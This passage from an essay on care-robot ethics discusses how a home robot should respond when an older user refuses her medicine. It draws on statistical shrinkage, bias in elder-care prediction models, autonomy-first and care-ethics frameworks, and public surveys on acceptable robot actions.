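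The models will still give different predictions for a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest that, because there are so few, an institution could have experts review each case, or could use whichever prediction favours the person. A care robot could adopt a similar rule. If one good model gives the woman a high risk of stroke and another a low one, the robot could tell her about both and not use the higher figure to press her. At present it may be unable to detect that the estimate is doubtful, because most clinical models give a single figure without its uncertainty, as Riley and colleagues (2025) complain in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*.

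### Combining her record with everyone else's

A robot also learns from the user herself. After a few weeks it has a record of which reminders she accepted, and it can combine this record with data from other users. A common way to do so is a weighted average:

estimate = (n × user's average + k × population average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of times the robot has observed the user, and k sets how much weight the population data gets. The estimate is the same as if the robot had already observed her on k evenings when she behaved like the average person. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each person's estimate towards the average.

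Suppose that users in general accept 80% of reminders and that k is 20. The woman accepts 1 of her first 10. Her own average is 10%, but the robot estimates that she will accept (1 + 16) / 30, or 57%, of reminders. After she has accepted 4 of 40, the estimate falls to (4 + 16) / 60, or 33%. The table shows the same user with other values of k.

| Reminders accepted | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
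| 1 of 10 | 33% | 57% | 74% |
| 4 of 40 | 18% | 33% | 60% |
| 20 of 200 | 12% | 16% | 33% |

Giving the population some weight helps because a user's early record can be misleading. A new user may refuse her first three reminders because she has visitors. Her record alone would give an estimated acceptance rate of 0%. With k at 20, the estimate is 70%, which is closer to the truth for most people.

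Developers would normally set k high if users are alike, because the average is then informative, and lower the more users differ. With an average of 80%, setting k at 20 means expecting, on the usual statistical assumptions, that about 95% of users have long-run acceptance rates between 60% and 94%. A woman who accepts 10% is so far outside that range that the formula attributes her behaviour mostly to chance. The setting may give the smallest average error across all users and still produce badly wrong estimates of her acceptance rate for months.

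So k can affect how the robot treats her, as well as how accurate its predictions are. Suppose the robot asks a second time whenever it estimates that she is more likely than not to accept. If she keeps accepting one reminder in ten, the second requests will stop after a little over two weeks with k at 20, but only after nearly eleven weeks with k at 100. An engineer who picks the higher value is deciding, perhaps without realizing it, that unusual users will put up with two more months of second requests. A company that sells the robot to health insurers, who want patients to take their medicine, has a financial reason to prefer the higher value.

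The user could have a say in this. She might not want to choose a number, but the robot could ask her how quickly it should stop suggesting something she has refused. Developers could also use different values for different purposes. A robot can reasonably rely heavily on other people's experience when estimating whether an unattended pan will catch fire, since one user's kitchen provides few examples. Her preferences about reminders are more personal, and she can tell the robot what they are.

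However, the formula does not include what she says. If she explains that she has stopped taking the tablet because it makes her dizzy, her explanation is more informative than forty evenings of data, yet the formula counts it as one more refusal. The formula also predicts what she will do rather than what she wants. If the robot asks three times and she gives in, it records an acceptance, and the next estimate rises because the pressure worked. Preference predictors, which estimate what a person who can no longer decide would have chosen, also have to infer that person's wishes partly from other people's.

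### Errors in data about older people

These calculations assume that the underlying data are accurate, which recent studies give reason to doubt for older people. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Predicting Future Falls*, reviewed 28 studies of models that predict falls among people aged 60 and over living in the community. They judged every model to be at high risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers built or tested it could make it look better than it is. Researchers had tested only one model on data from outside the original study.

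Gao and colleagues combined the results of the ten models for which enough detail had been reported. The average score was 0.79, which means that a model given one person who later fell and one who did not would rate the first as the higher risk 79% of the time. But the results varied so much that the plausible range for the score in a new population ran from 0.20, which is far worse than tossing a coin, to 0.99.

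Few of the studies reported whether the predicted percentages were accurate, rather than whether the model ranked people correctly by risk. A nurse deciding whom to visit first may need only a ranking. The calculation about the tablet needs an actual probability, and so would a robot weighing the chance of a fall against a user's wish to walk alone. A model that predicts twice the true risk for everyone would still rank them correctly, but a robot relying on it would overestimate the danger of every walk.

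Software that recognises what a person is doing also performs worse on older people. Khayami, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*, tested six types of model that use wrist sensors to tell lying, sitting, standing, walking and running apart. Each model's score combined how many instances it found with how often its labels were correct. The models scored 76–82% on 14 younger adults and 34–57% on 13 older ones, and the best models for the younger group were not the best for the older group. The model with the smallest gap scored 13% at recognising when an older person was lying down, which would be a serious weakness in a robot that watches for falls.

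Age probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The younger adults performed set activities for researchers, while the older adults wore a smartwatch for a week of ordinary life, which is harder to classify. The older adults also seldom lay down or ran while wearing it, so their scores for those two activities are based on little data. But training data clearly mattered. When Khayami and colleagues used a model that had first learned general patterns of movement from over 100,000 people, 45% of them aged 65 or over, the gap narrowed from 41 points to 12, and scores for younger adults fell by only about 2 points. Khayami and colleagues suggest that software should also adapt to each person's own movements and routines.

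Such errors also weaken the personal half of the formula, because more data about the woman helps only if the robot interprets it correctly. If the robot mistakes her sitting for lying down, forty days of observation will give it a confident but false picture of how she spends her time.

Another kind of age bias comes from what designers assume. In *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, Liedo (2024) describes "masked ageism", which arises from good intentions. One form is undue generalisation, such as presuming that every older person wants help with cooking. Liedo makes a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often robots make this mistake, but data could reinforce it. If a robot learns from records in which caregivers usually cooked for their clients, it may conclude that older people like others to cook for them, even though the records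 would look the same if many clients had wanted to cook and nobody had asked them.

### When statistics help the user decide

The woman may still misjudge her own risk of a stroke. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so someone who feels well can easily conclude that she doesn't need the tablet. Liedo gives the similar example of a user who should avoid salt but tells herself that she isn't that sick. The woman may also think she misses one tablet a month when the robot's record shows ten. Other people's experience and the robot's record can correct these mistakes, which matters because a person who decides on false beliefs may not get what she herself wants.

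Suppose, in the same invented example, that side effects still count as a loss of 2 units a year, but she dreads a stroke so much that it counts as a loss of 300. By her own values she should take the tablet, because it cuts her chance of a stroke by 0.01, a benefit of 3 units a year. She refuses only because she believes that the reduction is 0.001, which would make the benefit 0.3. If the robot tells her that a year of tablets prevents about one stroke among a hundred people like her, she may well change her mind. If it keeps quiet out of respect for her choice, it leaves her with a decision that she would reject if she knew the facts.

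This is a strong argument for telling her, in a form she can use. Liedo says that health information should be understandable, relevant and wanted, since people also have a right not to know. The robot should also tell her how rough the figure is and ask whether anything relevant is missing from the model, such as that she nearly fell twice last week. If she understands all this and still refuses, she most likely weighs the side effects differently, and repeating the statistic won't correct any mistake.

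People can also overestimate their risks. A user might keep taking a tablet that makes her miserable because she believes it is the only thing preventing a stroke. She needs the true figure as much as a user who refuses the tablet. A robot that uses statistics to support her autonomy would tell her that the benefit is smaller than she thinks and suggest that she talk to her doctor, even though she might then decide to stop taking it.

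## Frameworks that give the user's autonomy priority

If the woman knows her true risk of a stroke and still refuses the tablet, the robot's designers have to decide how much her refusal counts, because more data will not settle this. They could give the robot a value ordering, a ranking that determines which value prevails when two conflict. Some ethicists would put the user's autonomy at the top. Others, who start from the ethics of care, would rather not rank values at all.

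### Six values and the case for putting autonomy first

In *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, Draper and Sorell (2014) defend an ordering of six values that they devised for ACCOMPANY, a European research project (2011–2014) that adapted the Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with one arm, for older people who live alone. The intended user is mentally competent, but increasing frailty makes it harder for her to stay in her own home. Most of the six values apply to the tablet in more than one way.

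| Value | Meaning | When the user refuses her tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Setting one's own goals and choosing the means | She decides whether to take it |
| Independence | Carrying out one's goals without other people's permission, help or resources | A stroke could end it |
| Enablement | Having the means to achieve one's goals | A reminder helps if she wants the tablet but forgets it |
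| Safety | Being able to avoid pain and harm | The tablet makes a stroke less likely but may make her dizzy |
| Privacy | Pursuing one's goals unobserved | Nobody else learns that she refused |
| Social connectedness | Regular contact with friends and loved ones, and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet | A message might prompt her daughter to call, though the user didn't ask for it |

The argument for putting autonomy first runs roughly as follows:

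1. Competent adults may run their own lives and, within the limits of the law, may choose irrationally.
2. Old age alone doesn't make anyone less competent, so it would be seriously unjust to take decisions away from older people while leaving younger ones alone.
3. The robot's purpose is to help older people stay at home and live as other adults do for as long as possible.
4. A robot that regularly overrode its user's choices would defeat this purpose and treat her worse than a younger adult. When values conflict, her autonomy should therefore normally prevail.

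Under Draper and Sorell's test, anyone who wants to restrict an older user should be able to justify the same restriction to a competent middle-aged adult. No machine tells a 50-year-old man's family when he skips a pill, so a robot that told an older woman's daughter that her mother had skipped one would need some justification other than the mother's age.

The third premise is the most open to dispute because it depends on who supplies the robot and why. A health insurer might supply one mainly to reduce missed medicines, and could say that pressing the user to take them is part of the robot's job. The first two premises still rule out interference with her choice, since the insurer's aims give it no authority over what she swallows, but they don't show that the robot must do everything she asks.

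The ordering is not strict either. Draper and Sorell rank safety from serious harm almost as high as autonomy, and they let a threat to life override even an autonomous choice. They also give great weight to harm that would incapacitate the user, because it would make her more dependent and might narrow her later choices.

On an ordinary evening, the ordering clearly requires the robot to offer the tablet, accept her refusal, tell nobody and still fetch her book. Draper and Sorell would add an "ask me later" option to the robot's touch screen and remove the sad face that the ACCOMPANY robot displayed when a user declined its suggestions. Her doctor could not check her account against the robot's records without her consent, so she would be as free to mislead him as any other patient is.

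The answer is less clear if she refuses for months. Draper and Sorell suggest that the robot raise an alarm if missed medicine becomes dangerous, and that the user should not be able to override it. They don't say how great the danger must be. A threshold is fairly easy to imagine for insulin, because some people with diabetes fall gravely ill within days of stopping it. The danger from untreated blood pressure builds slowly. In the invented example used earlier, a year without the tablet raised the chance of a stroke by one percentage point. If that is enough to trigger the alarm, the robot will report many people who give up a preventive medicine, and safety will in effect rank first. The comparison with the man of 50 favours a higher threshold, though the alarm may then never sound for her.

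### What potential users said

Draper, Sorell and their colleagues tested the framework in the British, French and Dutch focus groups that discussed Louis, the poker player who doesn't want his family to hear about his falls. *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* reports that the 21 groups had 123 participants: 55 older people, 30 unpaid carers such as relatives, and 38 paid carers. The researchers described Louis and three other invented users, and inferred participants' priorities from how the participants dealt with each case. They didn't show participants the framework or ask them to rank values.

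Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that would heal better if she moved around. She ignores her robot's suggestions to walk to the window, and tells her nurse that she is moving more. Frank, 89, talks to one old friend about fishing roughly once a month. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old to make new friends. Nina, 70, has been rude to her daughter and her cleaners since having a stroke, and her robot withholds help until she says please and thank you. She wants someone to reprogram it.

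*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports that participants usually looked for a compromise. One paid carer wanted users like Marie to be able to adjust the robot's timetable, and an older participant suggested letting Frank try the forum and dropping the idea if he disliked it. The groups differed more about what should happen if no compromise worked. Older people tended to think that the user's wishes should then prevail. Unpaid carers relied on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were less willing to make concessions. One would have told Louis that unless he accepted fall alerts, they could no longer support him at home. This is closer to an ultimatum than a negotiation, and it shows that a preference for negotiation may do little to protect a user who depends on the other party.

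Some participants also took a broad view of what counts as acceptable persuasion. An older person in France suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that Frank would seem to come across the forum by chance, since changing people's minds sometimes takes "fair means and foul". Draper and Sorell point out that moral philosophers usually think deliberate deception undermines autonomy.

Participants trusted robots less than people to persuade users. Many doubted that a robot could reason with anyone. Some saw an advantage in a machine that never loses patience, but the same persistence could wear a user down until she complied. Participants also worried that Marie would become dehydrated if the robot tried to make her walk by refusing to bring her water. Reminders to take medicine were relatively uncontroversial, unlike using the robot to stop people smoking, drinking or sitting still.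 This suggests that the woman's first reminder would bother few people, but it doesn't show that they would accept a robot that kept reminding her after she had refused.

Opinions about Nina's rudeness to the robot varied between countries. In most of the older people's groups, at least some participants thought she could be as rude as she liked. Draper and colleagues found that the Dutch groups valued politeness more, even towards a machine, and were more willing to let the robot encourage it. Only ten older people took part in the Netherlands, so this is weak evidence of a national difference.

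Participants made their main exception to autonomy for Louis's falls. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if he had told it not to. The usual compromise was to give him time to get up first. He could choose whom the robot called and, within narrow limits, how long it waited, but he could not turn the alert off. One Dutch carer proposed that the robot call after ten minutes without movement, but the participants never agreed on a threshold.

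Draper and Sorell conclude that the findings generally support giving autonomy priority, but that safety may matter more than they had supposed. The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. They wrote the scenarios to bring out conflicts between their own six values, and they acknowledge that this almost certainly biased the results. They also analysed many of the transcripts themselves, looking for those values. Participants treated the robot as a servant when they thought it should obey Nina, and as a nurse when they thought it should not help Louis gamble, so they seem to have chosen the role to fit a conclusion they had already reached.

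If most people in a focus group favour fall alerts, that is a good reason to switch the alerts on by default, since every user starts with the factory setting, but a poor reason to stop Louis from switching them off.

### An agreement before the robot arrives

Some participants assumed that users had accepted certain terms before the robot arrived. One Dutch participant said that Marie had chosen to have the robot in her house and so had to accept what it did. Draper and Sorell had independently reached a similar idea, proposing that the robot's provider, such as a council or health authority, should make an individual agreement with each user.

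The agreement would explain why the provider is offering the robot, what it can do, and how the user can refuse or stop cooperating with it. The provider would ask the user which functions she would find useful. The agreement would also specify what data the robot keeps and who receives them. She could normally veto sharing data with a whole group, such as her relatives, or with one member of it. She might be able to pause the monitoring for short periods, for example during a private conversation. Ideally, the provider would discuss all this with her face to face. She might then try living with the robot for a while, and without it for a while, to learn what each was like.

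The woman's agreement might allow one reminder each evening, a second if she answers "later", and no messages to her daughter. If she often departed from the agreement, the provider would invite her to discuss whether to remove the robot. She would see the evidence and could explain it. The discussion might show that the terms were badly chosen, for instance because nobody had considered that the tablet could make her dizzy.

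It is less clear whether the agreement binds a user who changes her mind. Draper and Sorell consider a user who accepted a robot to help her do things for herself, but now finds it easier to have things done for her. In their view, the agreement "trumps the lazy autonomous choice of the moment", so the robot may decline to do the whole task. They suggest that a robot might not be wrong to "take control" when a user resists painful rehabilitation that she understood and accepted in advance. But they also say that nobody should compel users to keep to these agreements, and that the proper response when a user doesn't is to take the robot away.

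These statements fit together best if the agreement governs what the robot does for the user, not what it does to her. It can allow the robot to leave a cup in the kitchen for her to fetch herself, but not allow anyone to make her swallow a tablet, because in medical ethics a competent patient may withdraw her consent at any time. An agreement made months earlier might reasonably allow the robot to ask twice on an evening when she doesn't feel like taking the tablet. Once she has decided to stop taking it, those reminders no longer serve any goal of hers.

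A user may rely on the robot for company and for carrying things, so the prospect of having it removed could put much more pressure on her to take the tablet than losing a book for one evening would. Draper and colleagues reply that a person can be autonomous and still have to make difficult decisions and accept their consequences. Draper and Sorell compare the arrangement to accepting a car on condition that one gives the neighbours lifts.

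That comparison works only if the user could manage without the car. One older British participant said she assumed nobody had forced Marie to choose between the robot and a care home. An unpaid carer, by contrast, wanted users to sign that they were accepting the robot instead of moving into a care home. Under those terms, a woman who refused her medicine too often could lose her home, and her consent would mean little. As a partial remedy, Draper and Sorell mention dividing the robot's functions between several simpler devices. She could then return the one that reminds her about medicine and keep the rest.

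### Why a robot may have less right to interfere than a relative

Liedo takes a stricter view in her writing on ROB-IN, a Spanish project to develop a home robot for older people who are competent and can largely look after themselves. She thinks such a robot should never act paternalistically on its own initiative. It may promote its user's well-being, which she defines as expanding their possibilities for pleasure and health, but only in ways that respect their autonomy.

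Part of Liedo's case resembles the argument from equal treatment. Designers should presume that these users can decide for themselves, particularly because prejudice about age makes unjustified paternalism likely. But she also argues that a robot may be wrong to do something that a person could rightly do. She draws on the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho's view that paternalism is permissible only within certain relationships. For example, a parent, but not a stranger, may forbid a child to eat more sweets. Robots can't have the required relationship with anyone. If a user should avoid salt, her son might conceivably be justified in taking the salt cellar off the table, but her robot would not be, even if it had better information about her health.

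Liedo adds that a robot doesn't need this power because the user still has relatives and health workers who can deal with hard cases. This is less convincing for users who live alone and see few people, and makers often offer care robots to them. Still, a lack of visitors doesn't give the robot standing it lacked before. At most, it strengthens the case for helping the user reach someone.

A larger difficulty is that Liedo allows robots to take part in paternalism by humans if the humans' action is justified. Because people program every robot, a designer could describe almost any interference as the robot carrying out the daughter's decision. Liedo's rule constrains robots only if it requires a person to consider the particular case. A daughter who hears why her mother is refusing and then decides to visit is exercising her own judgement, but one who ticked a box marked "persistent reminders"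 six months earlier has not considered tonight's refusal.

Liedo takes a relational view of autonomy, which holds that people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships and social circumstances, and that these can strengthen or weaken the necessary abilities. Liedo emphasises self-knowledge, confidence in one's own judgement, support from others, and trust in experts whose knowledge one can't check. A woman whose family keeps telling her that she can't cope may stop trusting her own decisions, even if nobody ever overrules them.

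On this view, a robot can leave the woman alone and still do little for her autonomy. It could help more by showing her how her blood pressure has changed, putting her in touch with a nurse she trusts, and letting her control what the nurse sees. Draper and Sorell could accept all of that, but they disagree with Liedo about the alarm that a user can't switch off. Liedo says that the robot should not override the user's decisions in any sense, which seems to rule out such an alarm for a competent user who has clearly rejected it.

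### Care ethics: alternatives to a ranking

Care ethics starts from particular people's needs and relationships instead of general principles. The political theorist Joan Tronto divides care into noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person responds. The matching values are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, turned this into a design method called care-centred value sensitive design. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* explains that the method treats care as a practice that develops over time and is shaped by people's relationships.

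Designers who use the method describe the setting, the care activity, the people involved and the type of robot, and work out how the four values appear in that activity. They then ask what the robot would change. For example, a nurse handing over an evening tablet may notice that the woman is unsteady, or hear that she nearly fell on the way to the toilet. A robot that records only "refused" would miss this.

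Care-centred design could therefore favour a different response from a rule that always puts autonomy first. Under that rule, the robot would accept the refusal and keep it private. In care-centred design, attentiveness would mean finding out what was wrong, and responsibility would favour making sure that a person followed it up. The method doesn't settle what to do if the woman wants nobody to follow it up, since responsiveness to her then conflicts with responsibility for her health. There is also little evidence of how well the method works. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* notes that its authors knew of no empirical study that had followed it in full.

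*When Should We Use Care Robots?* (Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, 2015) adds a step called the nature-of-activities approach. Some activities are goal-directed: their main point is a result outside the activity, such as getting to work by car. Others are practice-oriented: much of their point lies in doing them, such as meeting friends for a drink. Many care activities are both. Lifting a patient gets her from the bed to the wheelchair, but it also lets a nurse see how she is and earn her trust.

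In some cases, designers can separate the two aspects. Children having chemotherapy must give urine samples, which can expose nurses to toxic residues. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe an imagined robot that collects the sample from the toilet but needs a nurse to confirm that she is nearby. The nurse then decides whether to send the sample to the laboratory or have the robot test it. The robot does the hazardous part, while the nurse stays in contact with the child and remains responsible for the result. A similar division might suit the tablet. The robot would fetch it and keep count, and a nurse would talk to the woman about why she had stopped taking it.

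Lifting is harder to assign to either a robot or a carer. One person may regard it simply as transport and prefer a machine, while another values the contact with a carer. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe consider both views legitimate and would leave the choice to the older person, because no further fact can show which is correct. This is much the same result as putting autonomy first, but they reach it for a different reason and only for people living at home. In a nursing home, they think the institution's rules and other people's responsibilities set stricter limits on residents' preferences. A resident there might have to accept a nurse bringing her tablet even if she preferred the robot, though she wouldn't necessarily have to take the tablet. They also warn that care providers could use robots to save money until nobody could choose a human carer.

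Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, reject the idea of a top value. They pair autonomy with vulnerability, the dependence on others that all human beings share, and hold that neither takes priority even in extreme conflicts. Following Kant, they also define autonomy more narrowly than "doing what one wants", since it requires people to act on principles that others could accept and to take others' autonomy and fragility into account. On this definition, the woman's refusal would concern her daughter as well as herself.

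Pirni and colleagues object to rankings mainly because designers can't foresee every situation, and each new rule for settling conflicts is likely to create others. The difficulty of deciding when to sound the alarm for missed medicine supports this objection. But a robot must do something when the woman says no, and two principles of equal rank don't determine what. Pirni and colleagues want robots to start with principles that give general direction and then correct themselves by learning from people's approval and disapproval. This still requires a ranking, because someone has to decide whose reaction counts for more if the daughter praises an extra reminder and her mother objects to it.

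### Irreversible harm, loneliness and pressure

The roboticists Amanda and Noel Sharkey imagined a user who asks a lifting robot to drop her from a high balcony. Almost nobody thinks the robot should comply, which seems to show that autonomy can't come first. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe, citing Sorell and Draper, reply that a human helper who respected her autonomy would also refuse. This answers the balcony example, but that example, like the diabetic resident's request for candy, is about help that a robot might decline to give, while the woman who only wants the robot to leave her alone isn't asking for help.

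Severe harm is a more serious challenge when respecting the user means doing nothing. Draper and Sorell would limit autonomy here because incapacitating harm makes people more dependent and restricts their later choices. But a stroke can have the same effects, so this argument is too broad and could justify pressing almost any preventive medicine on almost anyone. It also fails their own test, because in many countries a competent adult of any age may refuse even life-saving treatment.

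Draper and Sorell's argument about cost has a similar weakness. They suggest that people who willingly let themselves become dependent may treat taxpayers and relatives unjustly. They may be right, but a 50-year-old man who skips his tablets imposes the same kind of cost without setting off an alarm. The cost of a stroke doesn't justify monitoring the robot's user unless society is prepared to monitor him too.

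The case for overriding users is strongest when they can no longer act for themselves. Louis may be confident that he can always get up, but later find himself on the floor, unable to do so. If he is conscious and can speak, the robot can ask whether he still wants no help. If he doesn't answer, a call for help is much easier to justify, because his earlier instruction may not have covered this situation. The woman, by contrast, can reconsider her choice every evening. The risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to make sure she understands what could happen, but it doesn't entitle the robot to decide for her.

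Another objection is that some choices may not be fully the user's own. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone comes to want less because she has little prospect of getting more. Frank may say he is too old for new friends because he likes his life as it is, or because he has given up. Participants distinguished between being lonely and being alone. One knew three people in their nineties, two outgoing and one who would not go out, and said they had always been that way. Participants still generally favoured coaxing people to stay in touch with others, and Draper and Sorell infer that nobody should settle for loneliness through an adaptive preference.

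Relatives can call any choice they dislike adaptive, but a trial offers some protection against this. If Frank tries the forum once, free to leave at any time, and still doesn't want it, there is much less reason to suspect that he had merely given up. Draper and Sorell accept some pressure to try new things, for a limited time, if it helps a person make an informed choice. On Liedo's relational account, the first step would be to change the circumstances. If the woman refuses her tablet because she is afraid of getting dizzy while alone in the house, an evening visitor or a different prescription would address her reason, but another reminder would not.

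Pressure can distort a user's agreement as easily as a refusal. Some of the residents who agreed to motion sensors in their flats did so mainly to please a social worker, and the woman might take her tablet only because she fears losing the robot. A robot that respected autonomy would have to question reluctant agreement to some extent, whereas families question only refusals. Nobody has much incentive to program it that way, because everyone except the user sees an accepted tablet as a success.

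An abusive carer could also force a user to switch off the robot's monitoring, and a robot that put the user's instructions first would obey. Draper and Sorell cite a 2007 British survey in which 2.6% of people aged 66 and over living in private households reported mistreatment by a relative, close friend or care worker in the past year. They reply that a user who can switch the monitoring off might be no worse off than if she had never had a robot. That is true, but it sets a low standard. Obeying an instruction given under threat does nothing for her autonomy, because the instruction doesn't express what she wants. The agreement could provide for someone she trusts to ask her about it later, in private, while still letting her switch the monitoring off in the meantime.

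## Robot rules drawn from public surveys

Ethicists who put the user's autonomy first still disagree about when a robot should report that a user has stopped taking her medicine. The researchers Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems thought developers could settle such questions by asking the public. A developer would describe a situation, list the robot's possible actions, ask people which are acceptable, and program only those that nearly everyone accepts. Vanderelst and Willems invited readers of the robotics news site Robohub to take part in its *Survey* (2016), and in 2020 they published results from an online panel.

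### Why ask the public

Vanderelst and Willems saw problems with the two main alternatives. Developers who start from a philosophical theory must first choose one, and the theories tend to yield rules that are vague, inconsistent or too demanding to compute. For example, a rule to treat a user only in ways she could rationally accept doesn't settle whether a robot should message her nurse. Training a model on examples avoids the choice of theory, but the model can pick up biases in the examples, and often nobody can explain how it reached a decision.

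In a survey, people judge specific actions a robot could take, so developers can turn the answers directly into rules. Anyone can read the rules, dispute them and ask for changes. Vanderelst and Willems add that norms for human carers arise in a similar way, as groups work out which trade-offs they will accept. The main risk they saw was that people might disagree too much to produce a consistent set of rules, and they designed their study to test whether this was so.

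### What a robot may do when Annie refuses

The researchers recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. 304 people completed the survey, and 223 remained after the researchers removed those who failed a check question, seemed to be outside the United States or shared an internet address. These respondents were 19 to 67 years old, with a median age of 34, and few worked in health care.

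Participants read about Annie, who doesn't want to take the medicine her doctor prescribed. In each version of the story, she will develop one of eight non-fatal conditions if she doesn't take it. The researchers chose the conditions by disability weight, which ranged from 0.003 for the mildest to 0.778 for acute schizophrenia.

Respondents considered twelve things the robot could do. Six, such as recording Annie's refusal or informing her doctor or someone she trusts, concerned her privacy. The other six concerned her autonomy, and ranged from accepting the refusal or repeating the request to cutting off her entertainment, limiting her movements and physically restraining her. Respondents ranked the actions in each set by how much they violated her privacy or autonomy, then marked which of the twelve were permissible for each condition.

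To measure agreement on the rankings, Vanderelst and Willems used a statistic called Kendall's W. It is 1 if everyone ranks the actions in the same order and 0 if the rankings cancel out, so that every action ends up with the same average rank. The formula is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m people rank n actions. To find S, one adds up the ranks each action received, subtracts the average of these totals from each, squares the differences and adds them together. Suppose three people rank three actions, and two of them choose the order 1, 2, 3 while the third swaps the last two. The totals are 3, 7 and 8, S is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, and W is 168/216, or 0.78.

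Survey respondents agreed fairly well on which actions most restricted Annie's autonomy (W = 0.64), but much less on which most invaded her privacy (W = 0.37).

Respondents permitted more when the condition was more severe, and they accepted violations of privacy more readily than violations of autonomy. For about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than 75% gave the same yes-or-no answer. Adjusting for how invasive each respondent considered an action didn't increase the agreement, so their disagreement wasn't only about invasiveness.

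Vanderelst and Willems derived five rules from the answers:

| Rule for the robot | What respondents agreed on |
|---|---|
| Always repeat the request | Asking again is highly acceptable |
| Never restrain the patient | Restraint is unacceptable for all eight conditions |
| Always take some action | Doing nothing is less acceptable than the mildest actions, and clearly unacceptable for acute schizophrenia |
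| If the condition is severe, record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both | These steps are acceptable for the three most severe conditions |
| If the condition is less severe, never constrain the patient's autonomy | Most such constraints are unacceptable for the four least severe conditions |

Respondents reached no consensus about minor privacy violations when the condition was mild, or about the most invasive ones when it was severe. They also disagreed about which restrictions on Annie's autonomy a severe condition could justify.

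Some of the rules go further than the survey answers support. If people find a second request acceptable, the robot may ask again, but that doesn't mean it always should. The requirement to take some action after every refusal has even less support, because the clear consensus against doing nothing concerned acute schizophrenia. Vanderelst and Willems set out to find rules that almost everyone accepted, but agreement of just over 75% leaves nearly a quarter of respondents opposed.

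The rules are also of limited help with the woman's blood pressure tablet. If designers treat her condition as less severe, the robot should ask again and must not punish her, but no rule determines whether it may tell her nurse. If they treat it as severe because it can lead to a stroke, the robot should tell her doctor.

Annie will certainly fall ill without her medicine, but in the invented example used earlier, a year without the tablet raises the woman's chance of a stroke by one percentage point. Even if a stroke were as bad as acute schizophrenia, the most severe condition in the survey with a weight of 0.778, multiplying that weight by 0.01 would give about 0.008, which is far closer to the weight of the mildest condition than to those of the severe ones. This crude calculation leaves out fatal strokes and how long the effects last, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't apply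 the rule for severe conditions just because the tablet prevents something terrible.

The survey also did not separate severity from doubts about Annie's judgement. The most severe conditions were acute schizophrenia, severe depression and severe Parkinson's disease, all of which can affect decision-making. Respondents may have allowed the robot to inform her doctor because her illness was severe, or because they suspected that she wasn't thinking clearly. Only the first reason would apply to a competent woman with high blood pressure.

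Vanderelst and Willems think missing details explain part of the disagreement, and they expect people to agree more about a real robot in a known setting. This is plausible, since respondents had to guess why Annie was refusing and what the robot was like. But more detail could divide people. Some respondents who would let the robot pressure Annie might change their minds if they learned that the medicine makes her dizzy, while others might not.

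### Does it matter who owns the robot?

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the 325 responses to a public survey by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things for herself, orders her robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has advised her to stop. The initiative asked whether it should make a difference if her daughter or insurer had paid for the robot. In another case, Jack, who is 42, severely obese and unable to use his right side after a stroke, asks his robot for junk food against medical advice.

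More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should at least sometimes obey a patient who owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. The shift was mainly from "always" to "never". Almost half of those who thought a patient's own robot should always obey said that someone else's robot never should. Yet respondents were evenly split when the initiative asked directly whether ownership ought to matter.

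These percentages don't represent the general public. The Open Roboethics initiative recruited respondents for *Should ownership influence decision making of a care robot?* through an open invitation on its website, so they chose to take part and were probably more interested in robots than most people. The difference between the answers to the two ownership questions is more informative than the totals, because the same respondents answered both.

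Some people commented that owners may do as they like with their own property, while others said the patient's health should come first. A third group wanted a compromise, such as a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys, or one that the doctor and patient program together.

Ownership is a reasonable basis for some decisions about a robot. An owner can decide whether to lend it, and can perhaps refuse to let it buy alcohol with her money. But a hospital that lends a patient a wheelchair doesn't gain the right to choose where she goes in it, and buying the robot doesn't give a daughter authority over what her mother swallows. The poll was about help that a robot might decline to give, so even a large majority in favour of the owner wouldn't show that the robot may press the mother to take a tablet.

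A rule that gave owners more say would also favour wealthier users. Some people in Washington State receive an ElliQ through Medicaid, while others buy their own. It would be unfair if a woman had less say over her evenings because she couldn't afford to buy the robot.

### Would people in other countries choose the same rules?

*Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 301 people in the United States and 435 in China about household robots. Respondents read 15 scenarios in which two or three norms conflicted, and rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers published results for six scenarios, none of which involved refusing medicine.

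In one scenario, a robot overhears that a dinner guest may be allergic to a dish. American and Chinese respondents both most wanted it to tell only the host. But Americans firmly rejected doing nothing, rating it 1.66 on average, while Chinese respondents rated it 4.21. If a fire broke out or a pipe burst while the owner was in the bathroom, Americans preferred the robot to go straight in (5.35, against 4.32 for knocking first). Chinese respondents slightly preferred it to knock (4.79 against 4.56).

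Li and colleagues suggest that Chinese respondents tolerated inaction over the allergy because food allergies are rarer in Asia and people there take them less seriously. If so, the two groups may have disagreed about how dangerous an allergy is rather than about how much a guest's safety matters. Developers who based a rule on the Chinese answer would then be including a belief about medicine that could be wrong for a particular guest. An opinion survey about blood pressure tablets could have the same flaw, since many respondents won't know how much the tablets reduce the risk of a stroke.

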